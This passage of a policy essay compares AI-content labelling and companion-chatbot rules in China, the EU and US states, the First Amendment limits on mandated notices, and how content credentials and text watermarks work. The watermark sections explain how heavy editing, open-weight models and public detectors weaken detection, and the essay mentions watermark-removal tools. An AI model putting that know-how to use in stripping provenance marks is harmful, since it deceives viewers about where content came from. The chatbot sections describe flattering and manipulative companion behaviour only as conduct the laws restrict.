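These figures show that the authorities are active. But people in China made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua, and none of the enforcement reports gives the share that was labelled. Independent evidence is also scarce outside China, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of large platforms in the EU.

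OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* is the most useful account of everyday practice, and draws lessons from ten months of enforcement. It describes people wrongly flagged as using AI and "a thriving ecosystem of watermark-removal tools and techniques". It also finds that each platform's business interests shape labelling as much as the state's orders do.

### The case for making platforms responsible

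A platform handles a clip just before viewers see it, so it can turn a hidden mark into a notice without waiting for anyone to become suspicious. It can also catch content that rules on generators will miss, such as the output of a model running on a home computer. A regulator can inspect a dozen platforms far more easily than several hundred million uploaders. The official announcement of the measures, carried by zgm.cn, cites public calls for platforms to bear more responsibility.

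The objections mostly concern the third row of the table, where the platform has to guess. Platforms have a reason to flag too much if they expect punishment for missed clips, and to check less carefully if they earn money from synthetic videos. The legal study *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* criticises the measures for overlapping duties, inconsistent standards and a lack of remedies. The lack of remedies is a serious gap for a photographer whose real picture of a flood carries a "suspected" label.

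Reading metadata and displaying what it contains involves much less guesswork, so a duty limited to that would avoid most false accusations. But it would do little about the neighbour in Chengdu, and China accepts more mistakes to reach people like him. Viewers can at least tell from the wording when the platform is unsure.

### Which companion services the 2026 measures cover

Five agencies adopted the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services on 10 April 2026. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, which includes an English translation, notes that the December 2025 draft lacked the word "continuous" and so covered more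 products.

The measures do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research tools unless they involve continuous emotional interaction. A writing assistant that a user confides in every night is therefore a hard case. The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) also argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the core concepts need better definitions.

### Reminders, and what survived from the draft

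Article 18 requires three notices. Providers must take effective measures to tell all users that they are dealing with AI and not a human. If a provider discovers that a user shows signs of overdependence or addiction, it must remind them, with a pop-up or something equally conspicuous, that AI is generating the conversation. When anyone uses the service continuously for more than two hours, the provider must remind them to watch the time.

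In City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, the provision requiring a reminder after every two hours of continuous use does not mention dependence and is separate from the duties that dependence triggers. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the reminder among those duties.

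The draft, translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, already included all three notices, but the agencies softened the last one. The draft would have required providers to prompt users to suspend use after two hours, while under the final text providers need only tell users how long they have been using the service. The agencies also dropped the draft's pop-ups at first use and at every new log-in.

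New York and California also require timed reminders. The Chinese dependence notice differs because it responds to a particular person's behaviour, so it could arrive when they need it. Its content is less well chosen, because someone who has talked to a virtual partner every night for a year presumably knows that it is software, and the pop-up tells them nothing about their dependence. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, expect that users who know they are talking to a machine will be much less likely to become emotionally dependent, but they offer no evidence.

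Users can at least act on the reminder, because providers must offer an easy exit and end the conversation promptly when a user asks to leave. They may not prolong it to keep the user there.

### Flattery and emotional manipulation

Article 8 forbids "excessively catering to users", in Geopolitechs' translation, and the same item mentions emotional dependence, addiction and damage to people's real relationships. The agencies added the reference to catering to users when they revised the draft. A separate item forbids providers to use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights and interests. Article 10 forbids providers to make it an aim of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

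The clause on catering probably does not ban flattery in itself. In City-Yuwa's translation, dependence or addiction results from the excessive catering, and the same item includes damage to real relationships. A companion that tells a user once that they were right to be angry with their sister is unlikely to violate the clause, but one that says so every night until the user relies on it and stops speaking to her might. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reads the clause more broadly, as covering catering that either induces dependence or damages relationships.

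Providers must be able to warn of overdependence, but neither reading of the measures requires them to tell users that a chatbot tends to be sycophantic. The measures make companies responsible for changing their products, which answers the complaint that warnings shift responsibility to users. However, they give no test for when catering becomes excessive, and flattery alone doesn't bring a general assistant under them.

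### How companies complied

The largest companies removed user-built AI personas but kept their general assistants running. According to Just Security, Tencent's Yuanbao shut its personas down on 30 June. Doubao and Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, did the same around 15 July, after about ten days' notice. On the social network Xiaohongshu, some users mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved.

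The measures don't require providers to close companions for all adults. But their boundaries are vague, and providers must file a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. For a company whose main product is a general assistant, closing the personas was presumably the safest course. This protects user agency poorly, because adults who understood what they were talking to lost the choice to continue.

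ByteDance, which owns Doubao, sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, the companion app that regulators had penalised in April over labelling. Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July provided only that the app "may" require age verification. Its minor mode leaves only four personas, all tutors, but children can avoid it by registering with an adult's details. Smaller companion apps kept running.

The fines are unlikely to worry large companies. They start at 10,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. An order to stop the service would cost far more, and app stores must refuse or remove companion apps that break the rules. The penalties that the regulator publicised in September involved impersonation, sexual content and harm to minors, and none was for fostering dependence.

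### Monitoring users' emotions

The draft companion chatbot rules required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are. The final text drops that sentence, but providers must still identify risks to users promptly, and they can't respond to signs of dependence without watching for them. If a provider discovers that a user has extreme emotions, it must generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers can require users to give these contact details at registration.

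On the day the measures took effect, Xinhua (2026) reported that they require platforms to detect emotional distress. This could save the life of a person in danger, but it also means that companies examine other users' private conversations for signs of trouble.

Under the measures, providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from chats, and generally can't pass chats to third parties without the user's explicit consent. Users can delete their chat history. But these provisions restrict what companies do with data after collecting it, and they don't apply where other laws provide otherwise. 董 and 汪 want regulators to consider users' mental condition as well as age when deciding who needs special protection. That would target help better, but providers would need to know even more about their users. A fixed two-hour reminder is less targeted, but providers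 only need to track how long someone has been using the service.

### Labels and state control of content

The list that restricts excessive catering to users begins with restrictions on political content. Companion services may not generate material that incites subversion, spreads "historical nihilism" or runs counter to core socialist values, and their training data must conform to those values. A chatbot could comply with Article 8 by declining to flatter a user's political views or by declining to discuss them.

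In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models against China's wider content rules using 2,303 questions. Foreign models also largely complied, and the main differences seemed to come from the questions closest to ideology. A model's compliance score under such rules therefore partly measures political conformity, and is weak evidence of whether the model is honest with its users.

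辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the draft companion rules with American state laws. In 辛's account, American law lets users decide what form a relationship with an AI takes and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the product. Recognising that vulnerability makes a restriction on flattery possible. But it also lets the state decide which attachments are healthy, and the people who lost their personas in July had no say in that decision.

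The labelling measures contain no ideological test, so another country could copy the platform checks without the political rules. Copying the tracing deserves more caution. The regulator wants labels to show who generated content as well as whether AI did, and Xinhua describes the hidden metadata as a means of "tracing responsibility". The required fields identify companies and items, not people. But Chinese rules on synthetic media also require services to verify users' real identities, so a content number combined with a company's records could identify the person who made a satirical video. A labelling law can tell viewers that a clip is synthetic without creating that link.

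## American state disclosure laws and the free speech objection

States have written most of the American rules on AI notices, but the First Amendment limits what they can require. It protects the freedom to stay silent as well as the freedom to speak, so a company that must display a notice can argue in court that the government is unlawfully forcing it to speak.

### California's bot law of 2019

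California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, which took effect on 1 July 2019, forbids people to use a bot to deceive someone in California online. It applies only if the person using the bot intends to mislead the other about its artificial identity, does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message, and is trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. According to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), the law exempts online platforms and defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, automated.

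The law therefore requires disclosure from an account that poses as a nurse to sell a fake cure, but not from one that publishes machine-written poems under a woman's name. A bot that poses as a nurse but describes a vitamin accurately is a harder case, because its owner may not be deceiving anyone about the content. Schwartz (2019) adds that the law leaves public-service bots largely unaffected.

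Steptoe's *No Bots About It* traces the law partly to fears of election interference, such as Twitter bots posting fake news. Requiring every automated account to identify itself would have been a simpler way to deal with those bots, but it would also have covered accounts run by satirists, novelists and activists. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political speech since at least McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), a case about unsigned leaflets. Governments have much more freedom to punish fraud and regulate sales talk. The three conditions limit the California law to conduct that resembles fraud, which probably makes it easier to defend in court. They also make it hard to enforce, because a prosecutor has to prove what the bot's owner intended.

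### Companion chatbot laws in twelve states

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a notice that the user is talking to a machine, but they differ on who should get it and how often.

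*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. To be covered, a system must remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes customer service bots and tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Since 5 November 2025, operators have had to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The duty applies whether or not anyone is confused, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

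Alex Bores, a New York legislator, defended repeating the disclaimer in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He argued that people who know a companion is an AI still start treating it as human, and that an interruption can slow the growth of attachment. Experiments can test this psychological claim.

California's law covers more chatbots but guarantees a notice to fewer people. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so a general assistant might qualify even if it wasn't designed as a companion. Operators must notify adults only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are dealing with AI, then remind them of this and suggest a break at least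 every three hours. Every platform must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

An early version of the bill was much closer to New York's law. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, that version required a notice to every user at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that. Governing reported that the bill later narrowed considerably and lost support. But the threat of lawsuits may still lead companies to give some of the notices the legislature removed from the bill. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice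 even if they think most consumers would not be fooled.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* compares how often eleven of the states require reminders:

| Minimum frequency of reminders | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

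Hawaii is missing from that comparison. Before Hawaii's bill became law, Gluck and Fryc (2026), who track chatbot bills, listed reminders for minors every three hours among its provisions.

In New York, a 15-year-old who talks to an AI companion from 4 p.m. to 8:30 p.m. sees a notice when she starts and another by 7 p.m. In California, she sees the same notices, with a suggestion to take a break, if the company knows her age. If she registered as an adult, she may see no notice. In Washington State, from January 2027, she will see a notice at the start and then every hour if the company knows she is a minor or aims the product at minors. Otherwise, the adult interval will apply.

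The rules on what a company must know about a user's age therefore matter as much as the interval. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that California requires actual knowledge that the user is a minor, whereas Oregon requires only reason to believe it. Colorado and Georgia require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia limits that requirement to cases where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it. New York and Rhode Island have no special rules for minors, so the problem doesn't arise there. Gluck also finds it unclear how long a pause must be before California's three-hour clock restarts.

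Washington's enacted law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, "including when asked", according to Mayer Brown (2026). Several other states have such a rule for minors, but Tobey and colleagues identify Washington as the only one that extends it to every user. Like the EU's rule for users who ask, it gives people the information when they want it. But it is more intrusive than a reminder. Someone who has asked a companion to play a sea captain may not want it to break character and explain that it is software, and the law doesn't clearly exempt role-play.

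A pre-passage version of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) listed "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" among the techniques that operators must try to prevent when the user is a minor. This would restrict one kind of sycophancy but, like China's clause on catering to users, would not require a warning about it.

### California's AI Transparency Act

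A separate California law, the AI Transparency Act, covers AI-generated content. Legislators delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026, which, according to the National Law Review, was meant to match the EU's timetable. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the first duties apply to companies whose generative systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. The act covers images, video and audio but not text.

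These companies have three main duties. They must offer users the option of a visible label that is very difficult to remove. They must embed a hidden mark in every file containing a unique identifier, the system's name and version, and the date. They must also provide a free public tool that can read the mark. A company that licenses its system to others must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the marks. The state can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

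Suppose someone in Fresno uses such a system to make a realistic clip of a flooded street. He can decline the visible label before posting the clip, whereas a news site in the EU would have to label it and a user in China would have to declare it. The hidden mark stays in the file, but until 2027 his viewers learn about it only if someone checks for it.

From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must check what people post for origin data and display it clearly. Article 50 doesn't place this duty on platforms. Unlike China's rules, the requirement doesn't make platforms guess whether content is AI-generated, but a copy without readable data gets no label. From the same date, sites that offer generative systems may not knowingly offer ones that don't meet the marking rules. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let users attach origin data to what they capture.

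When the first duties took effect, the legislature was still considering changes. One bill, SB 1000, would remove the million-user threshold and the visible-label option. Another, AB 2713, would change the platform rules so that origin data stays in a file when a user downloads it.

### Industry's part in the drafting

Technology companies have helped write many of the chatbot bills. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found heavy industry input and reported that some laws enacted that year exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's law. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could cover products from Google and Meta. The bills also limited who could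 sue and narrowly defined when a company had to treat a user as a minor.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Hawaii's and Idaho's bills later became law. This does not prove that Google wrote the exemptions, and companies often have practical knowledge that legislators need. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, reasonably argued that Hawaii's rule could push companies to verify users' ages or collect more data about what users do.

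The exemption for embedded chatbots is much harder to justify. Someone who meets a chatbot inside a messaging service may not have chosen to talk to a machine, so if anything they need the notice more than someone who has deliberately opened a companion app.

### Federal pre-emption

State laws also face pressure from the federal government. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws on First Amendment and other grounds, and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous rules. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that an executive order can't override state laws the way an act of Congress can. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation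 Tracker* counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

Two drafts in Congress would go further and override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override them, but in exchange would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither was law when NPR reported on 18 September that there were no federal laws governing AI systems. The state notice requirements therefore remained in force, and the First Amendment was the more immediate threat to them.

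### The compelled speech argument

The objection rests on West Virginia v. Barnette (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. A compulsory notice also makes someone deliver a message that the government chose. Courts generally treat this as regulating the content of speech and apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few rules pass this test. The objection applies whether or not a chatbot's own output counts as protected speech, because the company itself must give the notice.

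The main exception comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because of the information it gives consumers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in holding facts back. Under the Zauderer test, a compulsory notice gets much more lenient review if it meets these conditions:

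1. It concerns the company's own goods or services, in a commercial setting.
2. It is "purely factual and uncontroversial".
3. It is reasonably related to a legitimate government interest. In Zauderer this was preventing deception, but several appeals courts have accepted others, such as health.
4. It is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

A disclosure law can fail a First Amendment challenge even when the notice it requires is accurate. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law requiring licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply Zauderer because the notice described services the centres did not provide and concerned a deeply controversial subject.

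The few rulings on AI and online platforms have reached different results. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law as compelled speech, but a federal judge refused to block it in March 2026. Lawfare reports that xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In Kohls v. Bonta (2024), a federal judge temporarily blocked most of a California law on deceptive election deepfakes. The law allowed parodies if they were labelled, but the required text was so large that it could fill the screen and obscure the joke. The judge left in place a requirement for a spoken disclosure in audio-only material.

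Colorado's defeat is more relevant to warnings about harm. The state wanted social media companies to tell minors how using their platforms might affect their health. *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025) calls these warnings "non-commercial disclosures", which puts them outside the usual scope of Zauderer. According to *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* (Calvert, 2026), the judge applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail because Colorado had not tailored it narrowly enough. Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit. NetChoice (2026), the trade association that won, has used the ruling to attack a similar warning law in Minnesota.

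### The three notices under the test

The notice "You are talking to an AI" fits Zauderer well because the company knows whether it is true, it describes the company's own product, and giving it is almost no burden. California's law fits best because it requires the notice only when the chatbot would otherwise mislead someone. New York's law is harder to justify because it requires the notice even for users who already know they are talking to an AI. The state would have to rely on Bores's argument about attachment, and evidence that reminders do not reduce attachment would make the repeated notices harder to defend. A general duty to identify bots would probably face strict scrutiny when applied to noncommercial speech, such as a campaigner's bot that argues about abortion.

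Washington's rule against chatbots claiming to be human needs a different defence, because it restricts what a chatbot may say instead of requiring a notice. The rule is easy to defend when a paying customer sincerely asks whether they are talking to a human, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. It is harder to defend when the user knows the claim is part of a story.

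An "AI-generated" label is usually factual too, but the person who has to use it may be an artist or a satirist whose work isn't commercial. Kohls shows that a label's size matters as well as its wording. California's AI Transparency Act mostly avoids this problem because it puts its duties on companies and lets users decide whether to add a visible label. Article 50's compulsory label for deepfakes would be much easier to challenge in an American court, and so would China's "suspected" label, because it is a guess.

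The warning "This system may harm your judgement" is the least likely to meet the second condition. It predicts an effect on the user that depends on the person, the question and how often the system flatters people. Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ambrose (2026), in the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, supports transparency rules but advises policymakers not to rely on warning labels and not to "scapegoat sycophancy". A company could easily find experts to call the warning controversial.

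The Ninth Circuit rejected a warning for a similar reason in National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta (2023). California wanted sellers of the weedkiller glyphosate to warn that it was known to cause cancer. One international agency had classed it as a probable cause, but most regulators disagreed, so the court held that the warning wasn't purely factual and uncontroversial. SB 243's statement that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" is milder, but it is also a judgement about harm, so it is probably the notice in that law most vulnerable to challenge.

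Courts can uphold warnings about harm when the evidence is strong enough. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that graphic warnings on cigarette packets met the Zauderer test. The evidence of harm from chatbots is far less settled than the evidence on smoking. A state could instead restrict the conduct itself, as New York's 2026 law on flattery aimed at minors does, or require a narrower statement, such as how often a model endorsed users' false claims in a named test. The test result would be a fact about the company's product, even if people disagreed about the harm. But the state would first need a test that measured sycophancy well enough to withstand a challenge from a company required to publish its score.

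## How watermarks and content credentials work, and how often viewers see them

European, Chinese and Californian law all rely on marks that software can read, because anyone can crop a visible label off a clip in seconds. Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a file, while watermarks are patterns in the content itself. Credentials carry much more information but watermarks survive more handling, so Google and OpenAI now put both in their images. Viewers learn nothing from either unless an app or platform reads it and shows the result, and audits in 2025 and 2026 found that platforms often don't.

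### Content credentials

Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the content credentials standard in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The group that oversees it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), now has hundreds of members, including camera makers, news agencies and most of the large platforms.

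Suppose an AI app generates a video of a flooded high street. The credentials work like this:

1. The app writes a record of how it made the file, including the company, the AI system and the time. A camera would record its own model, and an editing program would record the edits.
2. The app calculates a hash of the video, which is a short string of characters that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes. It adds the hash to the record.
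3. The company signs the record with a private cryptographic key that only it holds, and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.
4. A viewer's software uses the matching public key to check the signature, then recalculates the hash. If anyone has altered the record or the video, the check fails.

A sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists OpenAI as the issuer, gives the model and the time of generation to the second, and marks the signature as trusted. That is more information than any visible label gives. But the signature only proves that OpenAI made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. It can't prove that the statement is true. A camera, for example, can sign a photograph of a staged scene.

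Credentials are also easy to lose by accident. When someone uploads a video, the platform usually compresses it into new files of several sizes and drops the metadata. To keep the credentials, the platform would have to sign a new record that refers to the old one, because the new file has a different hash and the old record wouldn't match it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists format changes, resizing and screenshots as other ways to lose or break the metadata.

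### Watermarks in images and audio

An image watermark is a set of slight changes to the pixels, too faint for people to see, that a trained detector can recognise. Because the pattern is spread across the picture, it can survive a screenshot, which copies the pixels but not the file's metadata. Audio watermarks work the same way, using small changes to the sound.

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the most widely adopted system. Google uses versions of it for images, audio, video and text. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. MagicShot's *SynthID AI Watermark Hits Google Search and Chrome at I/O 2026* (2026), an AI company's blog post, describes the marks as durable against cropping, filters, compression and changes of speed. That is probably right for ordinary handling, but the claim comes from a vendor and is not test evidence, and no watermark survives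 every alteration.

Even when a checking tool works as designed, viewers can easily misread "not detected" as "real". If OpenAI's tool finds a mark, the file very probably came from OpenAI. But OpenAI warns that a file with no detected mark may still have come from one of its models, because the metadata may be gone, the watermark may have degraded, or the model may predate the marks. The tool also can't recognise other companies' output.

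### A watermark made of word choices

A text watermark has to use choices that the model was already making, because text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "grey" or "overcast", and the choice rarely matters.

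*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that is easiest to follow. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. It then raises the scores of the favoured tokens by a fixed amount. The model still picks a token that is overwhelmingly likely, but when several would do about equally well, it usually picks a favoured one. The split changes with every token, so no word is favoured throughout and a reader sees nothing odd.

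Someone who knows how the generator works can rebuild the split at each position and count the favoured tokens. They need neither the model nor the prompt. A person writing without knowledge of the lists will use favoured tokens only as often as chance dictates, so the test asks whether the count is too high to be chance:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the passage, $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary favoured at each step, and $g$ is the number of favoured tokens in the passage. Chance would produce $\gamma T$ favoured tokens on average. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that average. So $z$ measures how many standard deviations $g$ lies above the average for an ordinary writer.

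In a passage of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary favoured at each step ($T = 200$, $\gamma = 0.5$), an ordinary writer would use about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the passage contains 140, then $z = 40/7.1 \approx 5.7$. Chance would produce a count that high roughly once in 100 million passages. If someone rewrites the passage heavily and only 114 favoured tokens are left, then $z = 14/7.1 \approx 2.0$. Between two and three in every hundred human passages would score at least that high, so nobody could safely accuse a writer on that basis.

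Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a passage only if $z$ is above 4, which takes at least 129 favoured tokens out of 200. In theory, that threshold wrongly flags 3 human passages in 100,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the real rate was consistently somewhat higher at the same length and value of $\gamma$. Repetition can also mislead the test. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", and an article uses the full name twenty times, the test counts that pair twenty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each such pair only once.

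SynthID watermarks text differently. The model draws several candidate words using its ordinary probabilities, and the candidates go through a knockout tournament in which a secret key and the preceding words determine the winner of each match. Over many contexts, each word appears about as often as it would without the watermark, but someone with the key can detect that the words it favors in each context keep appearing. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but anyone who knows pi could later work out how the game was played.

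The Apple blogger John Gruber nevertheless attacked Anthropic's watermark, doubting that anyone could hide a signal in word choices without affecting the meaning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed the underlying idea at OpenAI in 2022, has the stronger argument. He points out in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that the model was always going to pick at random from a huge number of about equally good texts, so there was never one correct text for the watermark to spoil. Google also used the watermark on part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Gruber's worry fits the favoured-words method better, because that method does change the probabilities.

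### Short passages, edits and open models

The signal in a text watermark grows with the square root of the text's length. If 70% of the tokens are favoured, as in the example above, 200 tokens give a $z$ of 5.7, but 100 give only 4 and 50 give 2.8. A social media post or a one-paragraph product review may contain too few token choices for any detector to find a watermark.

Watermarks are also harder to detect in predictable text, whatever its length. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice. Anthropic expects weaker marks in factual passages and computer code. In one test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected the watermark in 98.4% of about 500 passages of 200 tokens each. The passages they missed were mostly predictable, such as those the model had memorised from human authors.

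Results from a current commercial system are much less impressive. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company built its own method, textGrain, instead of using SynthID for text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false alarm rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. OpenAI's detector missed more than the one in the 2023 test, even though its threshold was far looser. The two tests aren't directly comparable because they used different models and texts, but I would trust OpenAI's figures more as a guide to everyday use.

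Editing weakens the mark further. When a quarter of the words had changed, OpenAI's detector found only 17% of the passages. Losses can be steep with the favoured-words method because replacing one word can spoil the evidence from two positions. The new word is favoured only by chance, and it also changes the split for the word after it. If 50 of the 200 tokens in the example change and none are adjacent, about 100 positions fall back to chance. The expected count drops from 140 to 120 and $z$ from 5.7 to 2.8, well below the threshold.

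Light editing by a machine is hard to detect. If someone asks Claude to fix only the grammar of an essay, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and the corrections may be too few for a watermark to register. That is reasonable, since the EU doesn't require a mark for grammar correction. But a translation by Claude carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, argues that such marks both include too much and leave out too much. Anthropic claims only that a mark shows Claude was probably involved at some point, and says it can't distinguish writing from heavy editing. A mark therefore doesn't give a teacher or employer proof of authorship.

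Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest to watermark. The watermarks described above are applied when the model draws its next word, and people who run the model on their own computers control that step, so they can turn the watermark off. Researchers are trying to build the mark into the model itself. *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Abdalla and Vershynin, 2025) proposes a scheme designed so that even someone with access to most of the model can't remove the mark. The scheme would not help with models that other developers release without a mark.

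No method is likely to withstand every determined effort to remove it. Aaronson cites a mathematical result suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark can be foolproof, though he reports progress on marking concepts instead of individual words. Watermarks are therefore much better at identifying AI output from people who aren't trying to hide its origin than at catching fraud.

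### Who gets to check

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before it used one. Aaronson says its leaders feared customers would leave for a competitor that didn't watermark. The fear had some basis, since nearly 30% of ChatGPT users in a 2023 survey quoted by Willison (2024) said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. A law that binds every provider removes much of this problem, and Aaronson credits the EU with ending the delay.

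To comply, Anthropic is applying its watermark worldwide, because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI is marking eligible ChatGPT text only in the EU, but business customers elsewhere can switch the mark on. Both companies say their checks don't identify the user.

Ordinary readers still can't check most text for watermarks. OpenAI opened its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed marks and false alarms. Anthropic has also restricted access but plans to widen it. This caution is understandable, because a public detector would also let people test whether their edits had removed a mark. But readers learn nothing from a mark they can't check. On 2 December 2026, when the EU's grace period for older systems ended, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) quoted Aaronson as "disappointed"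 that the public had no effective detection tools.

Tools for images, video and audio are more advanced, but still fall short of what the law requires. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 providers in August 2026, after California began requiring providers to offer a public detector. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

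### Detectors that guess from style

Other detectors, from companies such as Pangram and GPTZero, don't rely on watermarks. The companies train software on human and machine writing, and it learns to recognise habits of phrasing. For example, Anthropic says AI models seem to use the word "quietly" more often than people might expect. These detectors work on text from any model and don't need a company's secret key. Aaronson refers colleagues who suspect students of cheating to Pangram as a first step.

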